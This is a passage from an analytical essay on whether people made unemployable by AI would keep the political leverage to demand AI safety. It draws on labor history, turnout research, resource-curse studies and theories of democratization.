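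Finland long allowed political strikes too. In spring 2024, its unions closed ports for about four weeks to protest changes to labor law. The government did not back down, and that May a new law limited political strikes to 24 hours. Finnish workers had the legal right to strike and a strong position in production, but they still lost because the government had a majority in parliament and was prepared to wait.

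Reddy argues that strikes shouldn't be judged only by what they win immediately. Courts and troops crushed many American strikes around 1900, but in her view those strikes made working conditions a public issue and helped bring about the labor laws of the 1930s. Her point is fair for labor law but less reassuring for AI safety, because a victory over AI companies that took 30 years might come too late.

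Legal protection also matters more as workers become easier to replace. Mine operators could not fire everyone who joined the illegal coal strike of 1969, but an employer able to run almost normally without its staff could dismiss all the strikers.

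## Do people without work still vote, protest and organise?

If AI made most adults unemployable, they would still make up most of the electorate. The electoral part of premise 2 would be easiest to defend if people without work stopped voting.

### An Austrian village in 1931

In the early 1930s, Austrian socialists disagreed about whether long unemployment made workers apathetic or revolutionary. Otto Bauer, who led the country's Social Democrats, suggested settling the question by studying Marienthal, a village near Vienna whose textile factory had shut, according to Marcus's *Austria*. Researchers directed by Paul Lazarsfeld worked there from November 1931 to May 1932, according to the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study*. In *An unemployed village*, Lazarsfeld (1932) reported that only 80 of the village's 1,500 people still had work.

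Lazarsfeld worried that villagers would resent being studied, so the team's ten psychologists all made themselves useful. They collected clothes in Vienna, visited each household to ask what it needed, and handed the clothes out at Christmas. They ran a sewing class and a gymnastics class, and placed students in the local political groups. They also collected library and shop records, diaries and even the accusations that villagers sent to the police about each other. But hardly anyone wanted to keep household accounts for the researchers, so the team made keeping them a condition of continuing the popular sewing class.

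Most people in Marienthal had given up politics, which had once been central to public life there. They didn't read newspapers even when they got them free, and they left political organizations even when these no longer charged them dues. Lack of time doesn't explain this, since they also borrowed half as many library books as before and often couldn't say how they had spent the day. But they denounced each other to the authorities more often every year. Lazarsfeld thought they had replaced political conflict with personal quarrels.

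He sorted the villagers by attitude and found that the groups also differed in income.

| Attitude | Share of villagers | Average monthly income (schillings) |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken: still making plans | 14% | 34 |
| Resigned: just able to endure | 47% | 30 |
| Broken: had given up | 39% | 23 |

The table suggests that poverty caused at least some of the apathy. Unemployment relief shrank the longer a person was out of work, and half of all suppers were coffee and a little bread. A government that gave unemployable people a decent income might prevent some of this despair. Marienthal was also a single village, and Lazarsfeld's evidence is about newspapers, meetings and clubs, which people can give up while still voting.

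### Who votes after losing a job?

American surveys provide better evidence about voting. In a 1982 study of the 1974 congressional elections, the political scientist Steven Rosenstone found that people who had just lost their jobs were less likely to vote than similar people in work. He thought that applying for benefits and coping with the loss left them little time or attention for politics. People who had been out of work for longer voted at nearly the same rate as the employed.

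Aytaç, Rau and Stokes (2018) repeated Rosenstone's analysis in *Beyond Opportunity Costs* for all 20 national elections from 1974 to 2014. Job loss significantly reduced turnout in 18 of them. The drop was about the same in 1982, when unemployment was highest, as in 2000, when it was lowest (7.6 and 7.0 percentage points). Turnout recovered as people stayed jobless longer, as Rosenstone had noticed, but mainly in elections when national unemployment was above 5.7%. In 1982, people who had been jobless for about three months were 3.8 points more likely to vote than people in their first month, compared with 1.1 points in 2000.

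Aytaç and colleagues doubt that the newly unemployed are too busy to vote, because other surveys show that they watch more television and sleep more. They think people who lose their jobs tend to blame themselves and withdraw. When unemployment is high, however, opposition candidates keep telling them that the government is to blame, and some of them become angry enough to vote.

In an experiment on 750 unemployed Americans shortly before the 2016 election, some read a story about a woman struggling to find work, and others read the same story followed by a passage blaming politicians for unemployment. The story alone made people feel less guilty but did not make them more likely to say they would vote. Adding the blame made them angrier and raised their stated intention to vote by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and by about half a point among those who had not voted in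 2012. The experiment suggests that whether jobless people vote depends partly on whether a politician has a reason to appeal to them, though intentions are weaker evidence than votes.

Incantalupo (2012), in *Does Unemployment Make People More Likely to Vote*, found a more optimistic result. The study compared people who lost their jobs in the four weeks before an election with people who lost theirs in the four weeks after it. Losing a job made people less likely to vote in states with low unemployment, but more likely to vote in states where it was high. People who quit their jobs didn't show this pattern, so extra free time probably doesn't explain it.

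These studies have a serious gap when applied to job loss from AI. Aytaç and colleagues included only people who were working or looking for work, and the recovery they measured took place over weeks. Their data would not include someone who had stopped looking because no employer would ever want them.

### Higher turnout in places with fewer jobs

Burden and Wichowsky (2014) found in *Economic Discontent as a Mobilizer* that higher unemployment in a county raised its voter turnout between 1976 and 2008, even though unemployed people were less likely to vote than people with jobs. Burden's explanation, quoted in University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Trump Has a Gut Feeling About What Covid-19 Means for 2020*, is that turnout rises once people see unemployment as "a communal concern".

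These findings are compatible because most people in a county with high unemployment still have jobs, and they may vote out of worry about losing them. Suppose 60% of employed people and 50% of unemployed people normally vote, and a slump raises both rates by 3 points.

| Adults without work | Turnout among employed | Turnout among unemployed | Overall turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 50% | 59.5% |
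| 10% | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| 60% | 63% | 53% | 57% |

When the share of people without work rises from 5% to 10%, the slump brings out more voters than unemployment keeps at home. At 60%, unemployment keeps more voters at home than the slump brings out, and overall turnout is lower than it was at 5%. Results from ordinary recessions may therefore be a misleading guide to mass unemployability.

But the last row is also reassuring, because people without work would still cast about 56% of the votes despite being 10 points less likely to turn out. A gap of the size that Aytaç and colleagues found could not stop a jobless majority from winning elections. Withdrawal would have to be far deeper to do that, perhaps as deep as in Marienthal.

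The effect of mass job loss on voting might depend on the welfare state. *The Welfare State, Turnout, and the Economy* (1992), a comparison of 29 countries, argues that hard times raise turnout where welfare provision is very weak or very strong and reduce it where provision is in between. If that pattern held, generous support would help keep people voting as well as relieve poverty.

### What a union adds to a vote

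A jobless majority would have trouble using its votes if nobody organized it. American unions do much of this organizing for their members and other working-class voters. They pay for campaigns, remind people to vote and tell them which candidates are on their side.

In *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box*, Feigenbaum, Hertel-Fernandez and Williamson (2018) measured how weaker unions affect elections. They studied right-to-work laws, which let employees in a unionized workplace stop paying the union while it still has to represent them. Because states that pass these laws differ from other states in many ways, they compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of a state border, before and after one state passed a law. The neighbors had similar populations and economies, and their voting had not been diverging beforehand.

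Most of the evidence comes from seven states that adopted such laws between 1980 and 2016, including Michigan and Wisconsin. The laws reduced turnout in presidential elections by about 2 points and the Democratic share of the vote by 3.5 points. Hillary Clinton lost both Michigan and Wisconsin in 2016 by less than a point.

The laws seem to have worked partly by taking away money and volunteers. Unions' share of campaign contributions fell, Democrats did not replace the money from other sources, and people in non-professional jobs were less likely to report being contacted about voting. After the laws passed, fewer legislators came from working-class backgrounds and state policy became more conservative. Other pro-business policies passed around the same time could explain some of this, although the results were similar when Feigenbaum and colleagues adjusted for several of them, such as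 strict voter identification laws.

A lower Democratic vote does not mean less support for AI safety regulation. The study is more useful for measuring how much political influence workers can lose while keeping their jobs and votes. Right-to-work laws only make it harder for unions to collect money. If employers no longer needed most workers, many unions would have no employer to bargain with and few members earning wages to pay dues. The Steelworkers relied on this kind of money to lobby for the 1970 workplace safety law.

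### Breaking the machines

Farm laborers in England had no vote or union in 1830, and machines were taking their winter work. Threshing, which separates grain from the husk, had provided up to half of a laborer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive. From August 1830, laborers burned barns and haystacks, smashed machines and sent threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing". *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) counts more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties.

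Caprettini and Voth used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to work out which parishes had threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with machines and 13.6% of those without. Discontented parishes might also have differed in other ways, so the researchers compared parishes by soil. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, which farmers grew less often on heavy clay. Parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines and fewer riots, but had been no calmer before the machines arrived. This is good evidence that the machines themselves caused unrest.

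The link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town, probably because laborers there could leave for other jobs. Caprettini and Voth treat this result as suggestive. The Appalachian case doesn't show how people would react to automation if moving away didn't help. In 1830, at least, people in that position were more likely to riot, but they could still find some work because farmers needed them for the harvest.

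The army put down the riots, and courts passed 252 death sentences, though the authorities did not carry out most of them. The riots may still have had some effect, as an earlier working paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in the affected areas. The published article does not repeat this finding, so it is weak evidence that people without bargaining power can hold back a technology.

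The riots also influenced national politics. In 1831 Britain held an election that was effectively a referendum on parliamentary reform. At most 3% of the English population could vote. Aidt and Franck, in *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, counted the riots within 10 kilometers of each of England's 244 constituencies and found that reformers gained more seats where there had been more riots. By their more cautious estimate, the riots explain about half of the reformers' gains since the previous year. The unrest had spread along the roads from one village in Kent, so they used travel time from there to check that the riots hadn't simply broken out where people already favored reform.

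However, Aidt and Franck found in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* that rural riots had no effect on how members of Parliament voted that March, when the reform bill survived by 302 votes to 301. Petitions and peaceful meetings mattered more, and urban violence had some influence. Both results could be right, because voters in market towns had seen the fires, while most members for small rural seats lived elsewhere.

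The 1832 Reform Act gave the vote to more property owners and better-off tenants, but not to the farm laborers who had rioted. Voters frightened by the riots had responded by sharing power with the middle class. Fear of unrest is one of several explanations historians give for why elites widen the vote. Unrest over AI could likewise produce a political response that does nothing about AI.

### The unemployed in the Depression

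In the early 1930s, when about a quarter of the US workforce was unemployed, Communist organizers helped set up Unemployed Councils in American cities, and council members physically stopped evictions. Evergreen State College's *The Chicago Unemployed Movement's Protests for Food and Housing* lists their demands, which included more relief money, unemployment insurance and public jobs. The organizers also tried to interest members in distant causes, such as opposing Italy's invasion of Ethiopia.

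In *The unemployed workers' movement*, a chapter of their 1977 book *Poor People's Movements*, Piven and Cloward argue that this disruption won relief. Crowds at relief offices made it hard for cities to refuse payments, and cities that ran out of money asked Washington for help. Piven and Cloward think the movement lost power once its leaders turned to building a national organization and lobbying. *Disruption, Organization, and Reform*, a critique of the book in *Dissent*, quotes their general lesson that the poor win "by mass defiance, not by the use of the regular political system."

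If Piven and Cloward are right, the councils had the same kind of leverage as Argentina's *piqueteros*. But they also think disruption works best when politicians are already in danger of losing power. In the 1930s that danger came largely from elections, so the protesters still depended on the political system they were defying. They also depended on the police being unable or unwilling to clear every building, which is less certain in a state with the automated policing that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

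Another movement of the 1930s worked mainly through elections. Francis Townsend, a retired California doctor, proposed paying $200 a month to people over 60 who stopped working, funded by a 2% tax on transactions. Supporters formed 8,000 clubs with two million members at their peak, according to UCI School of Social Sciences' *The Townsend Plan* (2024), and by the late 1930s more than 100 members of Congress belonged to a Townsend caucus.

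Congress never adopted the plan. But the Social Security Administration's *The Townsend Plan Movement* cites some evidence that the plan pushed President Franklin Roosevelt to propose Social Security, the public pension system that Congress created in 1935. Social Security bitterly disappointed Townsend's followers because the pensions were small, they did not start at once, and people had to earn them by working.

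### Voters who have stopped working

Retired people are the best evidence against the idea that electoral influence depends on having a job. They can't strike and most pay little tax on wages, but politicians who try to cut their pensions take a serious electoral risk. Vlandas, in *From Gerontocracy to Gerontonomia*, defines older voters by their position outside the labor market. Older Europeans are more likely than younger ones to vote and to belong to a political party, and governments with aging electorates tend to spend more on pensions and less on education. Vlandas argues that retirees' influence contributes to economic stagnation, because recessions and unemployment hurt them less than they hurt other voters.

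The political scientist Andrea Campbell argues in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security helped turn older Americans into the country's most active citizens. It gave them enough money to take part in politics and, by letting them retire, the time to do so. It also gave them a shared interest to defend, which gave parties and lobby groups a reason to mobilize them. Older people's participation rose as benefits grew.

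Campbell found that poorer retirees, who depend most on Social Security, are more likely than richer ones to act to defend it, even though richer people usually take more part in politics. Age and habit can't easily explain this, so it is Campbell's best evidence against assuming that older people vote more simply because they have settled in one place and formed the habit.

Like retirees, unemployable people would have time and a shared interest in their benefits, but they might not have the same claim to them. Retirees can say they paid for their pensions. Roosevelt wanted workers to contribute to Social Security for this reason, and said that with those taxes in place "no damn politician" could scrap the program. A 55-year-old accountant replaced by AI could make much the same claim, and would probably keep the habit of voting. A 20-year-old who had never found a job could not make that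 claim, and might face the suspicion that, according to Autor and Thompson, American lawmakers already show toward adults without work.

The Townsend clubs show that people can organize without having paid into a program. Their members demanded a pension that did not yet exist. But they had other advantages. Most could point to a lifetime of work, and younger people had reason to sympathize because they had aging parents and expected to grow old themselves. Unemployable people might find similar sympathy if AI threatened nearly everyone's job, but probably less if it affected only some occupations or regions.

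Whether people who live on a benefit stay politically active may depend more on how secure it is than on whether they paid into it. The resigned villagers of Marienthal depended on the government as much as any pensioner does, and Lazarsfeld noted that they could endure only as long as the relief laws stayed in place. But their payments were tiny and shrinking, and dependence did not make them politically active. American retirees receive enough to live on, by legal right, whatever they say about the government. If officials could reduce or withdraw a benefit at will, recipients might learn to keep quiet.

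A voting bloc like this also takes time to build. Social Security paid its first monthly pensions in 1940, and over the following decades retirees became the political force that Campbell describes. People who lost their work to AI might have only a few years to do the same before advanced AI arrived.

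## Would governments still answer to people they no longer need?

Retirees can threaten politicians with defeat, but only while elections decide who governs. Social scientists give three main reasons why rulers accepted limits on their power, such as elections: they needed people's taxes, they feared revolt, and they needed soldiers. AI could weaken all three at about the same time. How much that would matter depends on whether democracy still needs the conditions that first produced it.

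### Where the money comes from

In early modern England and France, kings who wanted money often had to bargain with assemblies of landowners and merchants, who wanted a say in government in return. The theory of the rentier state applies the same reasoning to rulers who don't have to bargain for money. *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (Smith and Waldner, 2021) traces the theory to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. Mahdavy observed that a government with enough oil money could grow without taxing its citizens, which made it more independent of them and better able to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later writers condensed the idea into the slogan "no representation without taxation".

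Most rich democracies are far from this. The table shows the average breakdown of tax revenue by source in 2023 for the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The figures are from the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025).

| Source | Share of tax revenue |
|---|---|
| Social security contributions | 25.5% |
| Personal income tax | 23.7% |
| Value added tax | 20.5% |
| Corporate income tax | 11.9% |
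| Other taxes on consumption | 10.8% |
| Property taxes | 5.1% |
| Everything else | 2.6% |

Social security contributions come mostly out of wages. Wages are also the largest source of personal income tax in all 29 countries that gave the OECD (2025) a breakdown, and they supply 60% to 80% of it in 15 of them. On these figures, wages directly provide roughly 40 to 45% of tax revenue in a typical member country. Workers contribute more than this in total, because they also pay tax when they spend their wages. In the United States, about three quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labor, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026).

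Suppose taxes on wages supply 50 of every 100 units of a government's revenue, and job losses cut that to 20. If the government replaces the missing 30 by taxing AI profits, its total revenue is unchanged, but only 20% of it now comes from workers. If half of all workers stopped paying tax, the government would lose 10 units, instead of the 25 it would have lost before. A safety rule that cut AI companies' profits by a third would also reduce its revenue by 10 units. For AI safety, this new dependence on AI companies may matter more than the reduced dependence on workers.

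Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien argued in 1985 that rulers historically gave the most say to taxpayers who could easily move or hide their wealth, because they needed those taxpayers' cooperation. By that reasoning, an AI company able to shift its profits abroad would gain the bargaining power that merchants once had. Ordinary workers have little of that power to lose, since most can't move abroad to avoid tax and employers usually deduct income tax before paying them. But they would lose the government's financial interest in keeping them healthy, educated and employed.

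### Does oil hinder democracy?

No state is yet funded by AI profits, so the best available evidence comes from oil. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using a democracy score from 0 to 10. It adjusted for income, religion, OECD membership, and how democratic each country had been five years earlier. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to become less democratic. A country as reliant as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points because of its oil. Other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. That fits the theory, because farming employs many more people and the money from its exports usually goes to private sellers.

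The damage was greater in poor countries. Ross worked out what would happen if a country of 20 million people discovered an oil field worth $10 billion a year. It would lose 0.93 points over five years if its average income were $800, but only 0.16 if its average income were $8,000. Large discoveries seemed to do no harm to democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

Ross also investigated why oil has this effect. When he accounted for how much each government raised in taxes, the apparent effect of oil shrank by 17%. Lighter taxation may explain some of the harm, but most of it must have other causes. Ross considered several. Governments can spend oil money on patronage or on police and soldiers, and a large state may keep independent civic groups from forming. Growth based on oil may also fail to bring the social changes, such as better education, that usually help democracy. He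 also quotes John Waterbury, a skeptic of the whole tax argument, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts but not pressure for democracy.

Even the 17% is hard to apply to AI, because Ross counted taxes on company profits together with taxes on people. In his data, a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have looked much like one funded mainly by taxes on wages.

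Comparing countries with each other can mislead, because Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in much more than oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), instead followed individual countries over time, with data going back to 1800. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. There was already a hint of this in a footnote to Ross's article, where oil no longer had a statistically significant effect once he allowed for each country's fixed characteristics.

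Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalyzed the same data and replied that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil had clearly obstructed democracy since about 1980. They argue that this changed because governments in developing countries only gained control of the oil money during the 1970s. If so, a valuable industry frees a government from depending on its people only when the government can collect the profits. A country whose workers lost their jobs to foreign AI companies might have less money from any source, which is a different problem from being a rentier state.

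*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022), a later study, found that 33 of 36 countries had become more democratic ten years after their oil production peaked. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the general trend, and by about 20 points among larger producers. This is better evidence than a comparison of Saudi Arabia with Denmark, because it tracks changes within the same countries. But it offers little reassurance about AI, because AI won't run out as oil does.

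Smith and Waldner think the findings conflict partly because researchers have tested different claims, with some asking whether oil makes a country less democratic and others whether it helps existing dictators survive. Researchers have also measured oil wealth differently. The original theory was about oil's share of government revenue, whereas Ross used fuel exports as a share of the whole economy. A worldwide average can also hide regional differences. Since the early 1980s, Latin American oil producers have become democratic while Middle Eastern ones have stayed autocratic.

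Smith and Waldner conclude that the political harm from oil is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that even there it may be an illusion. In *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, they argue that the data include only the states that survived. If oil helped some tiny monarchies become independent, while larger neighbors absorbed similar ones without oil, the data will contain many monarchies with oil and few without it. Oil will then seem to have caused autocracy when it only helped certain autocracies survive.

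The best-supported claim is probably the narrower one in Ross (2013), *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. That is a good reason to worry that AI revenue would help dictators stay in power, but a weaker reason to expect it to turn democracies into dictatorships. Citizens can still lose influence while their country remains a democracy. Smith and Waldner describe a 2008 study of American states, with data going back to the late 1920s, which found that oil and coal wealth went with lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor. Governors in those states therefore had less reason to fear being voted out.

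### Three countries with oil

Two dictatorships with similar resource wealth can treat their people very differently. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, each country had resource income of just over $8,000 per person, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's small circle kept the money.

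Eibl and Hertog think the difference lies in how much each ruler feared his people. Oil-rich rulers would rather keep the money, but they spend it on welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. The sultan of Oman faced a left-wing rebellion in Dhofar province when he came to power in 1970, and he won partly by building roads, wells and clinics there. Omanis' lives became much better, but they had no way to vote him out. A public in that position could live well on AI profits and still be unable to make its government regulate the companies that earned them.

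Norway is the hopeful case. About 30% of the state's revenue comes from oil, and its national fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each resident. Yet Norway has regulated the industry that made it rich, tightening its supervision of offshore safety after a floating platform, the *Alexander L. Kielland*, capsized in the North Sea in 1980 and killed 123 people. Norway already had a stable democracy and a capable, fairly honest civil service when it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which *The Intelligence Curse* cites, suggests this is why it did well. In the study, most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

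Norway still needs its workers, though. Personal income tax and social security contributions provided 45% of its tax revenue in 2023, according to the OECD, not far below the average of 49%. Norway shows that a democracy can keep control of a hugely profitable industry, but only in a case where its citizens still pay much of the tax.

### Taxing an economy without workers

How much money could a government still raise from work? Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive an upper limit. Let *α* be the share of output that goes to owners of capital, including AI, and let *ε* measure how much less people work when the government taxes their wages more. The most it can collect from labor, as a share of everything the economy produces, is

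(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)).

The table uses *ε* = 0.5.

| Labor share | Revenue-maximizing tax rate on wages | Maximum labor-tax revenue, as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 75% | 50% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 1% |

All American taxes come to about a quarter of output. If labor's share of output fell to 30%, a government could in theory still raise that much from wages, but only with a tax rate of roughly 80% or more, which few voters would accept. If labor's share fell further, the government would have to find most of its money elsewhere. Korinek and Lockwood point out that total wages could still grow if AI made the economy much larger, so workers might pay as much tax as they do now. But the government would depend on them for a smaller part of its budget.

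Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying more on consumption taxes as wages shrink, and eventually taxing AI capital directly. This makes sense as a way to raise money without discouraging investment. But a consumption tax doesn't restore leverage to someone who lives on a government payment. If the government pays a person 100 and takes back 30 when they spend it, the government is still 70 worse off than if it had paid them nothing.

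The model also assumes that taxes are set by a benevolent planner who cares equally about everyone's welfare. This assumption, common in economic studies of taxation, allows Korinek and Lockwood to show that a country without workers could afford to look after its people, but they do not claim to show that its government would choose to.

### Giving way to avoid a revolt

People who pay no tax can still threaten a government with revolt. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), use this threat to explain why rich elites gave the poor the vote. In their model, an elite facing an uprising can repress it, hand out money or share power. Handing out money may be cheapest, but the poor know that the elite can stop paying once their chance to revolt has passed. A lost war or a depression, for example, can make a revolt easier to organize, but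 only for a while. The vote is a more believable promise because it lets the poor set taxes in later years too.

The elite concedes the vote when the threat of revolt is real but temporary, and when it would lose more by repressing the poor than from the redistribution voters would choose. If the poor could threaten revolt at any time, the elite would have to keep its promises of money and might never need to share power.

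Suppose the elite has an income of 100, a successful revolt would take all of it, and voters would tax away 30. If repression costs 40, the elite is better off extending the vote, but if automated policing cuts that cost to 10, it is better off using force. The elite's choice can also change if the majority becomes poorer. If people who have lost their wages would vote to take 60, the elite would prefer repression even at the original cost of 40.

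People who lost their wages to AI would have more reason to rebel and less to lose by it, but they might have much less chance of succeeding. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that AI surveillance could detect nearly all major threats to a regime, and that cheap autonomous drones could make armed uprisings hopeless. Once the threat of revolt passed, it might also never return. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, that makes promises of future payments hard to believe, so people would be wise to insist on lasting rights while they could still cause trouble.

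Repression would probably become easier, for two reasons. First, rulers who rely on people to carry it out risk having their orders refused, and automation would reduce that risk. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Second, repression disrupts an economy that needs its workers, whereas a curfew on people without jobs would reduce output very little. However, data centers and power lines are hard to guard, so even a small rebellion could do expensive damage.

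Mass job loss could make redistribution more or less of a burden on the elite. Voters without wages would want more of it, but AI might make the elite so rich that it hardly noticed the cost. If the elite's income rose from 100 to 1,000 and a decent living for everyone else cost 50, it could prevent unrest by spending 5% of its income rather than half. It might still refuse to share power, because a voting majority could demand far more than 50 or restrict the technology that produced the income. The likely outcome would then be closer to Oman, where a ruling monarch controls the oil revenue, than to Norway, where an elected government does.

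People in the United States and most other democracies already have the vote, so the more relevant part of the theory is about how they could lose it. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites support a coup when they would lose less from it than from democratic taxation. AI could make coups easier by reducing the number of soldiers and officials who must cooperate.

Historical evidence partly supports the model. The Swing riots appear to have helped British reformers win the election of 1831. But in a 2012 study of regime changes between 1980 and 2000, Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman reported that conflict over redistribution played a part in only just over half of the moves to democracy. It drove fewer than a third of the moves away from democracy, which suggests that the threat of high taxes is not usually why democracies fall.

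In *Inequality and Democratization* (2014), Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue instead that the push for democracy often comes from newly rich groups who want to protect their property from the state. If that is right, the owners of AI companies might defend courts and parliaments out of self-interest. But a parliament strong enough to protect their property would not necessarily regulate their products.

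### Soldiers and the vote

Rulers have also needed people to fight for them. Stanislav Andreski argued in *Military Organization and Society* (1954) that societies tend to be more equal when a larger share of the population serves in the armed forces. Rulers have to keep soldiers loyal, and a population with weapons and training is harder to oppress. In ancient Athens, poor citizens rowed the warships and gained political influence as the city came to depend on its navy.

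Some modern extensions of the vote fit this explanation. Swedish socialists campaigned around 1900 for "one man, one gun, one vote". In 1918, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to those aged 19 or 20 who had served in the First World War. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting men for Vietnam who were too young to vote.

Technology has already made mass armies less useful. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied the armies of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. They concluded in 2014 that railroads made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century by moving and supplying them. By the late twentieth century, armed forces could deliver explosives accurately from far away, so huge armies were no longer worth the cost. Autonomous weapons would continue this trend.

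The link between fighting and voting has many exceptions. From 1849 to 1918, Prussia conscripted ordinary men while its voting system gave the rich far more weight in the state parliament. Black Americans served in both world wars, but Southern states kept most of them from voting until the 1960s. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without requiring them to serve in the military. The Soviet Union had one of the largest conscript armies in history but held no free elections until its last years. War seems to have helped reformers when governments badly needed cooperation, but it has neither guaranteed democracy nor been necessary for it.

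Governments that depend on people's work do not reliably answer to them either. Planters in the American South depended entirely on their slaves' work and used whips and patrols to get it. Migrants do most of the work in several Gulf monarchies today and have no vote there. A ruler who needs people has reason both to listen to them and to control them, and the ruler's choice depends on whether they can organize, leave or refuse. Kulveit and colleagues therefore probably overestimate how much people have been protected in the past by their government's need for them. This weakens the argument about AI, because if being needed did less for people than the argument assumes, they have less to lose by becoming unnecessary.

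### Can democracy outlive its causes?

The best reply to all these theories is that they explain how democracy began, not what keeps it going. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, but neither country took the vote away from young men. Fear of revolution now leads few politicians in either country to extend rights to the poor, yet the poor can still vote.

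Political scientists have several explanations for this staying power. Parties that lose an election usually accept the result because they expect to win another one. Judges, officers and officials build careers on following the rules, and anyone who wants to break them has to persuade many others to join in at the same time. None of these explanations directly requires most voters to have jobs.

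Rich democracies have been particularly durable. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi, in *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997), found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, when its income per person was about $6,000 in 1985 prices. This might suggest that democracies would survive if AI made their countries richer still.

Przeworski and Limongi's data can't show whether wealth protects democracy when most people earn nothing, because every rich democracy they studied still depended heavily on its people's work. A high average income meant that many people earned a good living. Ross criticizes them for leaving out the oil-rich states of the Middle East. Including those states would not have changed the result for democracies, since they were autocracies throughout. But they were the rich countries that came closest to not needing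 their own citizens' work, so there was no democracy in the group to show whether it could survive under those conditions.

The end of conscription is limited as evidence for a similar reason. Britain and the United States stopped needing most young men as soldiers but still needed them as workers and taxpayers. Mass unemployability would remove those needs too.

A few unusual countries offer a closer test of whether governments answer to people they don't need. Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, lived on phosphate exports after it became independent in 1968. For decades it charged its citizens no income tax, and foreign workers did much of the mining. It remained a parliamentary democracy, though its governments wasted most of the money. In a country that small, many voters know their representatives personally, which may do more than taxes to keep politicians responsive.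 Kuwait is a larger and less encouraging example. Its citizens pay no income tax, and for most of the time since 1963 they have elected a parliament that could question ministers and block laws. In May 2024 the emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. However, Kuwait was never a full democracy, and earlier emirs had also suspended parliament.

A country can keep holding elections even when the public has little control over policy. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008), Acemoglu and Robinson distinguish formal power, such as the right to vote, from the power that comes from money, organization or force. Elites who lose formal power have a reason to build more of the second kind through lobbying, bribery or violence. Policy may then change much less than the constitution does. An AI industry that supplied a third of a government's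 revenue could block a safety law without a coup if it persuaded a few committee chairmen that the budget depended on the industry.

The speed of each change matters for AI safety. Democratic habits tend to wear away over years or decades. After 2010, Hungary's government took several years to bring much of the press and judiciary under its influence, while still holding elections. If dangerous AI arrived soon after mass job loss, most established democracies would probably still be working much as they do now. But a government could come to depend on AI revenue much faster, perhaps within a few budgets, and that alone could make it reluctant to regulate the industry.

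## Are workers pressing for AI safety today?

Workers' demands today are a test of premise 5, that people would have used their leverage to demand AI safety. The screenwriters and dockworkers who bargained over AI and automation in recent years were protecting their jobs. Most union demands about AI in 2025 and 2026 were also about protecting jobs, or about how employers use AI at work. Unions asked for limits on AI that could cause a catastrophe much less often.

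### Jobs first

Some unions want AI companies to pay for the jobs their products replace. The presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers endorse a bill to do this in Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a collection of statements supporting the bill of that name. The bill would tax large technology companies to fund job training and a stronger safety net. Displaced workers may badly need the money, but the bill would not restrict what AI companies can build. It would also tie aid for workers partly to those companies' success, much as payments per ton of coal gave the miners' union a reason to accept machines.

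Unions have also won some control over AI at work. In 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, a union-backed bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire people. On September 30, 2026, he signed a set of bills regulating AI in the workplace, and the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which had sponsored them, declared victory. Nationally, the AFL-CIO's technology institute has joined three other organizations to produce policy briefs on AI. The first covers unemployment insurance, and the second covers bargaining rights (the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*).

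Rules like these can make AI safer where people use it. For example, a nurse who is allowed to overrule a hospital's software can catch its mistakes. But the same nurse has no say over whether the developer tested the model for knowledge of biological weapons.

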